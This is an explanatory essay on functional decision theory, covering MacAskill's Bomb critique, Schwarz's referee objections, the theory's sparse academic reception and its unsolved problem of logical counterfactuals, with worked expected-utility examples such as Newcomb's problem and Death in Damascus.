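# Functional decision theory after MacAskill's critique: its academic reception and its unsolved problems

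## What does functional decision theory say, and why did MacAskill reject it?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two theories philosophers usually defend, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The moral philosopher William MacAskill rejected FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. People still argue about the post's central example.

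Under all three theories, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Values below are in dollars, which stand for whatever the agent cares about.

### Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Now that she has left, the agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

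Under EDT, she should work out the expected utility of each act given that she has learned she did it, and choose the act with the highest. Learning that she has one-boxed would make her 99% sure of the million, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The 2017 paper gives $999,000, a misprint.) Learning that she has two-boxed would leave a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes.

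CDT tells her to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box. If the probability that it is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

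Under FDT, she should choose the output of her decision function that would lead to the best result if every computation of that function returned it. A decision function is the rule that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. If the predictor made the forecast by working through the agent's function, then imagining that the function returns "two-box" means imagining that the predictor also forecast "two-box" and left the opaque box empty. The FDT agent therefore compares $990,000 with $11,000, as the EDT agent does, and one-boxes.

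FDT and EDT can recommend different choices when the predictor doesn't model the agent's reasoning. Suppose she only tests for a gene, which 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers carry, and fills the opaque box for carriers. EDT's figures stay the same, because one-boxing is still strong evidence that the box is full. But an FDT agent's genes don't depend on what her decision function returns, so she reasons like a CDT agent and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

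| | Predictor runs the agent's function | Predictor tests for a gene |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box: $990,000 against $11,000 | One-box: $990,000 against $11,000 |
| CDT | Two-box: $1,000 better either way | Two-box: $1,000 better either way |
| FDT | One-box: $990,000 against $11,000 | Two-box: $1,000 better either way |

Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment about contracts to argue that a gene and a predictor should be treated differently even if the statistics are identical. Suppose a CDT agent is offered, well in advance, a contract that binds her to one-box. If the predictor is going to study her reasoning, she will sign, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the money depends on a gene she was born with, signing gets her nothing. So even by CDT's standards, the two cases differ in a way that matters to the choice.

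### Subjunctive dependence

The paper calls that difference subjunctive dependence, the relation between two processes whose results match because both compute the same function. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both display 7336 when working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display it, yet anyone who reads one display can be confident about the other, barring a fault. Suppose that both calculators also happen to be pink. If the owner of one had bought a green model instead, the other would still be pink, so their colours merely correlate. In the paper's account, Newcomb's predictor and the agent are related in the same way as the two displays, while the gene and the agent's choice are related more like the two colours.

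FDT's formal definition is close to CDT's. In the formulas here, V is the value of the outcome, a is an act and x is what the agent has observed. An EDT agent picks the a that maximises E(V | Act = a, Obs = x), the ordinary conditional expectation. A CDT agent replaces "Act = a" with "do(Act = a)", using an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sets a variable's value and updates only what is causally downstream of it. An FDT agent applies the same operator to the output of her decision function given x, and updates only what subjunctively depends on that output.

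A function's output is a mathematical fact, so an agent using functional decision theory has to ask what would be true if a mathematical fact were different, as if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Claims about what would then be true are called logical counterfactuals (philosophers call them counterpossibles), and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of them.

MacAskill attacked a further consequence of FDT. The theory treats the observation x as an input to the function, and the agent does not use it to rule out possibilities before she weighs her options. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if she foresees that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees both full and follows CDT or EDT compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. The FDT agent takes only the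 million, because she asks which response to full boxes would have served her best, and agents who would take both seldom see full boxes. Her expected payoffs are still roughly $990,000 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking both.

In effect, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face. She scores it by her prior, the probabilities she held before she saw her present evidence.

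Parfit's hitchhiker, a case with the same structure, makes that verdict seem less perverse. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue a man dying in the desert only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. CDT and EDT agents would have nothing to gain by paying once they were safe in the city, and the driver can tell, so she leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she rescues him. Many people who would take both transparent boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay.

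The paper also considers a case in which an FDT agent knowingly takes a large loss. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a leak that would cost the agent $1,000,000, and she starts the leak only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. It refuses even when it has the blackmail letter in hand and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it, and it loses the $1,000,000. So two years before MacAskill's note, the theory's inventors had already accepted a similar but milder counterexample.

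### MacAskill's note

MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought. Forethought's profile *William MacAskill* also lists him as a co-founder of effective altruist organisations including Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. He wrote the note because the researcher Carl Shulman had suggested it as a low-effort way to find out why the LessWrong community took FDT so seriously and academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper, described himself as "not much of a decision theorist", and asked readers to take the exercise as a sign of respect. He nevertheless thought the problems were fatal to FDT in its current form.

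Several of MacAskill's objections concern what the theory leaves open. Real predictors might rely on nationality or past behaviour without modelling anyone's reasoning, in which case FDT would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was meant to motivate it. He considers FDT less a theory than a "promissory note" without an account of logical counterfactuals. He also argues that a tiny physical change could turn a mere cause into a predictor and so reverse what is rational under FDT, and that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Finally, he finds the claim that FDT agents get the most utility either ambiguous or question-begging, because CDT and EDT each interpret "expected utility" differently.

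A defender of FDT could answer most of these objections by supplying the missing definitions. That would not answer the Bomb case, where the objection is to what FDT clearly recommends.

### Bomb

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor, whose failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never again meet another agent or face a choice that anyone has predicted, so reputation and future dealings give her no reason to choose Left.

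CDT and EDT agents take Right. MacAskill argued that an FDT agent takes Left because, if her function had returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, the Left box would have been empty, and she would have saved $100.

Whether that is so depends on what the simulated agent sees, which the story does not specify. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), raised this in a comment under MacAskill's note. UDT is a close relative of FDT on which an agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, then the real agent's reaction to a visible bomb has no influence on the prediction, and UDT recommends Right, as the other theories do. The theories disagree only if the prediction concerns what the agent does on seeing the predictor's note, so we will assume it does.

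Let D be the cost in dollars of burning to death. FDT compares the policies using the probabilities that hold before the agent sees the note. If her policy is to take Left on seeing the note, the predictor will almost certainly foresee this and plant no bomb. She burns only if the predictor errs, so the policy has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴. A policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left therefore has the lower expected cost unless D exceeds 10²⁶, and $10²⁶ is around a trillion times the world's annual economic output. An agent who thinks no finite sum could outweigh the smallest chance of burning would choose Right under FDT too, but the same view would make it hard for her to justify everyday risks such as crossing a road.

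If the agent reads the note and believes it, she expects to lose D by taking Left and $100 by taking Right. Anyone who would pay $100 not to burn to death should therefore take Right.

The same conflict arises without the gruesome death and the extreme odds. One commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err more often. If she errs once in a hundred times, a policy of Left costs $10 on average and a policy of Right about $100, but an agent who can see the fine in Left must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. In this version, "Right" probably feels much less decisively correct.

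MacAskill drew a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, from the case. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the outcome of each of her possible acts should choose the one with the highest payoff. Expected utility was invented to handle uncertainty, and this agent has none. He anticipated the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything, and replied that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose.

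*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, makes the point more bluntly, saying that the rarity of such a case is irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb in the box.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had read the note in draft, replied that rarity is what matters. Demski compared the agent who meets the bomb to a gambler who lost a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. A MIRI colleague who posts as Vaniver compared MacAskill's argument to calling the victims of a plane crash foolish for having boarded. Demski added that anyone who poses such a problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should be judged by its results across that whole process. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left almost never meets a bomb.

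The analogies are good, but a gambler who has lost cannot take back her stake and nobody can get off a plane in mid-air, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right. Saying that she has already placed her bet treats the policy as the thing she chooses, which a defender of CDT or EDT denies. Vaniver conceded that the step from weighing only what an act causes to weighing everything needs justification, and that the case for it had not been as compelling as he would like.

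The two sides use different probabilities for the same bomb. Given a policy of Left, the defender puts the probability that the bomb is in Left at 10⁻²⁴, as the agent would have done before learning where the bomb was, while the critic puts it at 1, as the agent does now. Both calculations are correct, and neither refutes the other. Guaranteed Payoffs cannot settle the disagreement, because it only tells the agent to use the later probabilities when they are certain, which is the point in dispute. Demski's standard cannot settle it either. He observed that someone who accepts that standard could just as well say that CDT and EDT fail in Bomb, because they don't maximise expected utility as calculated at the start.

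MacAskill tried to show that judging by the prior is absurd in itself. In his example, someone thinks they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that they prefer hummus. Judged by the prior, he argued, they should still choose avocado. Demski replied that the prior ranks policies, and it ranks "eat whichever you turn out to like" above "eat avocado regardless", so evidence still guides the choice. This seems right, and it answers the charge that the standard is incoherent, but it gives a critic no reason to adopt the standard.

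Each side also has cases that are awkward for the other. Guaranteed Payoffs forbids the hitchhiker to pay, as several commenters pointed out. It also makes an agent miss out on a profitable bet that Vaniver described. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins two dollars or loses one, but it pays out a win only if it predicts that the agent would pay after a loss. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents a round on average, but one bound by Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after a loss and so never collects a win.

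Bentham's Bulldog argues against FDT by imagining a predictor who puts the whole world to sleep and wakes you only if he foresees that, thirty years later, you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg. A defender can't reply that you made a good bet and lost, because you were woken. The defender has to say that you are obliged to cut off the leg, much as the hitchhiker is obliged to pay the $1,000. Readers who agree about the hitchhiker but find the obligation to cut off the leg ridiculous have intuitions that neither theory captures.

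Some defenders of FDT deny MacAskill's claim that the agent is certain of her payoffs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a LessWrong post, points out that the predictor's simulation of the agent also seems to see a bomb and a note, so the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, choosing Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real agent's Left box empty. If she cannot rule this out, she is not certain of her payoffs, and the principle does not apply.

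This defence is ingenious but narrow, because it depends on the agent being simulated. A commenter on the post replaced the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. She then cannot be a simulation, yet FDT still seems to recommend Left. Dai noted that even with a simulation, a person who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, should take Right, since taking Left makes no difference to her if she is simulated and kills her if she is real. UDT cannot accommodate that kind of selfishness, which Dai thought acceptable in an AI's values but a real problem for a theory meant for humans.

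Demski's best argument compares what each theory would recommend to someone designing an agent. Before the predictor has acted, a CDT or EDT agent choosing how to decide in later problems of this sort would often choose FDT over her own theory, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. MacAskill can accept much of this. On the view he calls global CDT, acts and characters are each judged by their own effects, so it can be right to be the sort of person who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to defect when actually in one. The same distinction would let him say that a disposition to take Left is worth having, but that taking Left is a mistake when the agent can see the bomb there. He suspected that FDT, as a theory of the best decision procedure, addressed a different question from CDT and EDT.

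## How have academic decision theorists received the theory?

Few academic decision theorists have discussed FDT in print, and most of those who have assessed it publicly reject it. A journal turned down Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory, but in May 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of philosophy's leading journals, published a different presentation of it by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein.

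### The rejected paper

The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the rejected paper and published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revision. He found this understandable, given that the top philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He said that disagreeing with the theory was no ground for rejection: "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers." He thought a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and that this one met only the first of these standards.

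Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that the paper switched between two definitions of an act's value. In some passages, the value depends on what would happen if the agent did the act. Many defenders of CDT already define expected utility that way, so FDT would be a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen. In other passages, the value depends on what would happen if FDT recommended the act. The two definitions give different results in blackmail cases. Refusing to pay scores well under FDT because blackmailers tend not to threaten anyone whose theory recommends refusal. FDT therefore scores refusing largely by outcomes in which the agent is never threatened and so never refuses. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to keep only the second definition.

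Schwarz also faulted the paper's scholarship. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which present views that closely resemble FDT and start from similar cases. He also objected that they treated CDT and EDT as obviously faulty, although defenders of each theory reject the supposed counterexamples. He doubted their claim that a representation theorem for CDT could easily be adapted to FDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic constraints chooses as if maximising expected utility. His doubt was partly that the theorem assumes an act is certain to happen under the supposition that it does, and FDT violates this assumption in blackmail cases. He also worried about supposing mathematical falsehoods, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not justified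 their claim that FDT agents do better than others.

### The published paper

Levinstein and Soares avoided several of these faults in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). In the preprint, they give a single definition, with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", and credit Gauthier and other philosophers with related ideas. They admit that FDT needs an account of logical counterfactuals and also an account of similarity between algorithms, which nobody yet has.

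The paper's case against EDT involves a homeowner who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer knows whether it does and can accurately predict whether she would pay him. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it is infested and she will refuse, but not otherwise. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Homeowners who would pay have infestations as often as those who would refuse, and they lose an extra $1,000 whenever their house is sound.

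The paper's argument against CDT uses a case called Death on Olympus. Death, a perfect predictor, tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already decided where to wait. She can stay, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so she ends up $500 ahead after the cost of the climb.

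| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, either city pays more than Olympus. The traveller can't change where he is, so climbing Olympus is irrational under every standard version of CDT. Yet she knows that he will be wherever she goes, so she will get $0 if she goes to a city and $500 if she climbs. Agents who follow EDT or FDT will climb.

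Only FDT gives the answer that Levinstein and Soares want in both cases. This will not persuade a philosopher who rejects either answer, and Schwarz said he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong. But in each case FDT agrees with one of its established rivals, so a reader could accept both answers without considering the verdicts that trouble MacAskill most, such as taking the box with the bomb.

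### Does FDT get the most utility?

Schwarz thinks FDT is false, and his reasons start with those verdicts. He thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin if you are certain you will never be in such a position again. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The remaining argument, and the one Yudkowsky and Soares care about most, is that FDT agents end up with more utility.

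Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on which people are compared. Among people who have received the threat, CDT agents do better, because they pay and lose $1, while FDT agents refuse and lose everything. Among all the people a blackmailer might have threatened, FDT agents do better, because he leaves most of them alone. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how it performs across many decision problems, however the agents got into them, but he admitted that he couldn't prove this test was better.

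In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill listed the different ways the 2017 paper states the claim. Sometimes it is about how well FDT agents do over their lifetimes, sometimes about how well they do on average over many runs of one dilemma, and sometimes about what an agent would receive in worlds other than her own. The lifetime version is the most common, and under it, which theory does best depends on the world. For example, if people burned FDT agents at the stake, you would want your child to follow another theory.

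Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by limiting the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. Some limit like this is reasonable, since any theory does badly where people punish its followers. But a defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on what is already in the opaque box. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. An FDT defender can answer that this prize depends on behaviour in a different problem, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent does in Newcomb's problem itself. That answer works only if the agent's present choice settles the earlier prediction in the relevant sense, which a defender of CDT denies.

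Bentham's Bulldog has a weaker argument about a lesion that causes both smoking and ill health. EDT agents avoid smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion, so he expects them to be healthier on average than FDT agents and to beat them by the FDT agents' own test. But giving up smoking doesn't remove a lesion, so if a whole population followed EDT and gave it up, they would have as many lesions as before and would miss the pleasure of smoking.

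In Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. Schwarz concluded that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this situation.

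A commenter objected that the case is inconsistent. If every ancestor faced the choice and followed FDT, the first ancestor had no such father to consider, so he would have chosen not to have children and there would be no descendants to face the problem. Schwarz replied that he had only meant that the son's choice matches the father's with high probability, which removes the contradiction. He added that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such a case.

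A policy of having children does better only if we count people who never exist. Suppose a childless life is worth 10, a miserable one 4 and non-existence 0, and that father and son choose alike nine times in ten. Before anyone is born, a policy of having children is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Among the people who are actually born, those who refuse get 10 and the others get 4. Someone who finds the first comparison bizarre has a reason to distrust expected value before birth as a standard for judging policies.

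A defender might instead call Procreation unfair, since the son's existence depends on his father's behaviour and not on his own. This reply is risky for FDT because the theory treats the father's decision as another run of the son's decision function, just as it treats the prediction in Newcomb's problem. A rule that excluded Procreation would therefore seem to exclude Newcomb's problem too.

Judging decision theories by their success also has at least one academic defender. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that the riches of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise to other problems. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that applying his approach to dispositions leads to one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, which is one of FDT's stranger verdicts.

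*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) takes the argument from success further, contending that if people can partly read one another's decisions, and those decisions are modestly correlated, everyone does better the more people follow FDT. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT in a world like ours, but he pointed out that evolution could also produce cooperation by changing what agents care about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A CDT agent who minds her clone's years as much as her own will count two years in total if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so she can never do worse by staying silent. Pride can similarly lead a CDT agent to resist blackmail, if he would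 rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay.

### Acts and algorithms

MacAskill suspects, as other critics do, that FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT. His suspicion rests on a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness, and he reads most of the case for FDT as an argument about which decision procedure to use. He argues that FDT would be a poor answer to that question too, because no human brain could do the calculations for any of the three theories at every moment. The best procedure, in his view, would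 be a messy set of heuristics suited to the agent's surroundings.

MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, evaluates characters, motives and rules by their causal effects, separately from acts. It therefore favours a cooperative character only when having one leads to better outcomes, for instance because the dilemma will recur or because other people can see what you are like and treat you accordingly. He thinks this gives FDT's defenders everything they want.

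Global CDT doesn't recommend cooperation between twins who meet only once. Suppose two people with identical psychologies sit in separate rooms, each must choose whether to cooperate, and nobody will ever find out what either is like. One twin's cooperative character has no effect on the other's, so under global CDT she should be a defector as well as defect. Her twin reasons the same way, and both do worse than two FDT agents would. MacAskill can accept that result, but FDT's inventors set out to avoid it.

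It is also doubtful that FDT assesses only algorithms. Its formula gives every act an expected utility, as CDT's does, and Levinstein and Soares explicitly say that FDT tells agents which act to perform. According to the LessWrong post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a decision theory needs a rule for comparing options, which specifies what to suppose different, what to hold fixed and what may vary as a result. On that description, FDT competes directly with CDT by offering a different rule for comparing options.

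MacAskill's reading still has some basis in the 2017 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one you hoped she would never learn. This is an argument about what sort of agent to be. To reach a conclusion about acts, they also need the premise that an act is rational if it comes from the best way of deciding, which MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog both reject. One could also hold that there are several notions of rationality, one for acts and another for characters or algorithms, and that they sometimes conflict without any of them being the real one.

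### How many academics accept it?

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem, but not about FDT. Of the 1,071 people who answered, 39.0% chose two boxes, 31.2% chose one box and 30.8% gave other answers, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Some respondents chose more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough.

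Specialists lean much further towards two-boxing. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21%, or about ten people, favoured one. Those ten could have supported either EDT or FDT, since both recommend one-boxing, so there can't have been many FDT supporters unless some answered that it depends on the predictor. A question about transparent boxes would have been more informative, because CDT and EDT agents both take two boxes in that case.

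In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog claimed that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. He had first counted Levinstein as the one who did, but then corrected the post. Levinstein was one of the two people who brought FDT into *The Journal of Philosophy*, but his later work suggests that he doesn't accept it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) notes that FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and refers in passing to FDT's flaws, "whatever they may be".

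Some defenders object to counting only academics. They say that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies or independent research organisations, and that a good share of them accept some form of FDT. That may be true, but the defenders give no count. The figure of zero is also one blogger's impression, not a poll result.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should distrust a view that nearly all the experts reject after considering it at length. There is little evidence that the experts have considered FDT at length. In 2019 MacAskill could point to only one public discussion of it by an academic decision theorist. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, presented CDT and EDT as the two competing theories and put Levinstein and Soares in a footnote, among proposals "less discussed in the literature".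 It is safe to say that very few academic decision theorists accept FDT, but it is much less clear how many have studied it closely.

### Trouble for CDT

Philosophers who reject FDT are not necessarily happy with CDT. In a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Levinstein and Soares call Random Coin, Death again predicts whether the traveller will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for her there. She can pay $1 for a coin whose outcome he can't predict, and let it decide where she goes. The coin gives her an even chance of surviving, worth $500, so buying it is worth $499. If she doesn't buy it, she is certain to die. But a CDT agent reasons that Death is in one city or the other, so at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of being safe. Going there without buying the coin is worth at least $500, so she declines it. Schwarz denies that CDT gets this wrong.

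Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2021 that the same reasoning can cost a CDT agent money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the customer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since the customer can buy at most one box, she must have predicted that he would leave at least one, so at least one contains $3. With only two boxes, one of them must have at least a 50% chance of containing $3. A CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. The box he chooses contains $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average.

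Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left it empty. He gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average for his dollar, a loss of 25 cents. He can work this out in advance, yet CDT still recommends buying. An EDT agent would not buy, and neither would an FDT agent if the seller had modelled the agent's reasoning, so the case counts against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT.

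Some academics working on these problems try to repair CDT instead of replacing it. Cooper and colleagues start from the possibility that an agent in Newcomb's problem is a simulation run by the predictor. An agent who gives this a probability of one half and follows CDT will one-box. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000, so on average she gains $499,500. They extend the idea to predictors who don't literally simulate anyone. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with suitable beliefs about who she might be can follow CDT and still adopt the policy that would have looked best in advance. All of their methods require the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's probability of choosing each act. When the prediction jumps, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs of this kind make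 CDT agree with the best policy.

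## Why are logical counterfactuals and updatelessness still unsolved?

FDT's defenders don't yet have a satisfactory general rule for working out what else would be different if an agent's decision function returned a different output. Outside simple problems, it is also unclear which prior the agent should use to score her policies.

### Supposing something mathematically false

Supposing that a decision function returns something other than its actual output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 7337. The sum is actually 7336, so the supposition implies that 7336 = 7337. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by 1,000,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box would contain a million dollars.

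In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason from a false supposition by accepting whatever follows. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. If FDT agents did the same, the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

An agent could try to suppose that her decision function returns a different output while keeping the rest of arithmetic fixed. Schwarz objects that her probabilities would then be incoherent. She would still be certain of the basic axioms, which entail that the function does not return that output, and no ordinary probability function gives 1 to a set of axioms and 0 to something that follows from them. He also asks whether supposing a different output in this problem would change the function's output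 in other problems. If it would, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Philosophical logic offers limited help. On David Lewis's standard account, every counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is automatically true. Logicians are still developing systems for such conditionals, such as the recent *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). But a logic only separates valid inferences from invalid ones, whereas an FDT agent needs to know whether a particular predictor's forecast would change with her choice.

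Schwarz wondered why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who one-boxes. Such people are possible, so the supposition isn't contradictory, and a predictor who had examined one would have filled the box. This approach seems to work less well for twins in separate rooms. If one twin had been a different kind of person, the other might not have been, but supposing a different output for the function they share changes both twins' choices.

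Demski thinks logical induction answers much of the charge of incoherence. It assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a logical inductor as treating each statement as a stock and setting a price for it each day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. An agent using logical induction can accept the axioms and still be unsure what her own function returns.

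She can also assign a probability to "my function returns 'one-box' and the opaque box is full", and so work out how likely the box is to be full given that she one-boxes. But this is the probability she would assign on learning that she one-boxes, which is what EDT uses. Demski concedes that logical induction has so far yielded only this kind of evidential conditional, which matches FDT's verdicts in some problems but not in general.

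His best evidence that something better exists is modal UDT, a toy model in which the agent chooses by searching for proofs. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first act that it finds a proof would bring the payoff in question. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the best payoff is $1,001,000. If the agent found a proof that two-boxing would bring this, it would two-box and get only $1,000, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system contains no such proof. The agent therefore moves on to $1,000,000, proves that one-boxing would bring it, and one-boxes.

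This theory is precise, but it works only in a world simple enough to prove theorems about. Demski also acknowledges that toy models of this kind fail when the agent can simulate the predictor, because the agent works out the forecast, treats it as settled and takes both boxes.

### Does CDT have the same difficulty?

Demski's most ambitious reply was that CDT can't avoid the problem either, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, supposing that a physical event had gone differently means supposing something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint, under the heading "Impossible Interventions", that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same.

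Schwarz asked who had ever said that. He replied that when a CDT agent considers one-boxing, she considers a situation in which her decision function returns "one-box", and that nothing about this situation is impossible. He thought this was clearly true on Lewis's, James Joyce's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT, and plausibly true on Pearl's.

Pearl's version is explicit enough to check. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) illustrates it with a population in which some people have a lesion that encourages smoking and causes cancer. One equation determines who has the lesion. The others give smoking as a function of the lesion and other influences, cancer as a function of the lesion and smoking, and utility. To find out what would happen if someone smoked, we delete the equation for smoking and set that variable to "smokes" in the others.

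The three remaining equations are consistent. They describe a person whom some outside force has made to smoke, whatever her inclinations. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Pearl's method cuts the act off from the agent's reasoning, but the situation it describes is possible, as Schwarz says.

Demski later withdrew his argument based on physics. A commenter under MacAskill's note pointed out that we can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. The change would break a physical law, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed that saying "physics is math" is not enough.

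His objection about where the equations come from is stronger. An FDT agent also deletes an equation, the one for her function's output, and recalculates the rest. Given a model, her calculation is as well defined as a CDT agent's, and CDT takes its model as given too. Demski doubted that causal models are always easier to learn. A robot playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

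That may be true of exact copies, but CDT has an advantage nearly everywhere else because we can test causal claims by intervening, as when we flip a switch to see whether the light comes on. We can't test FDT's counterfactuals this way, because nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input and see which forecasts change.

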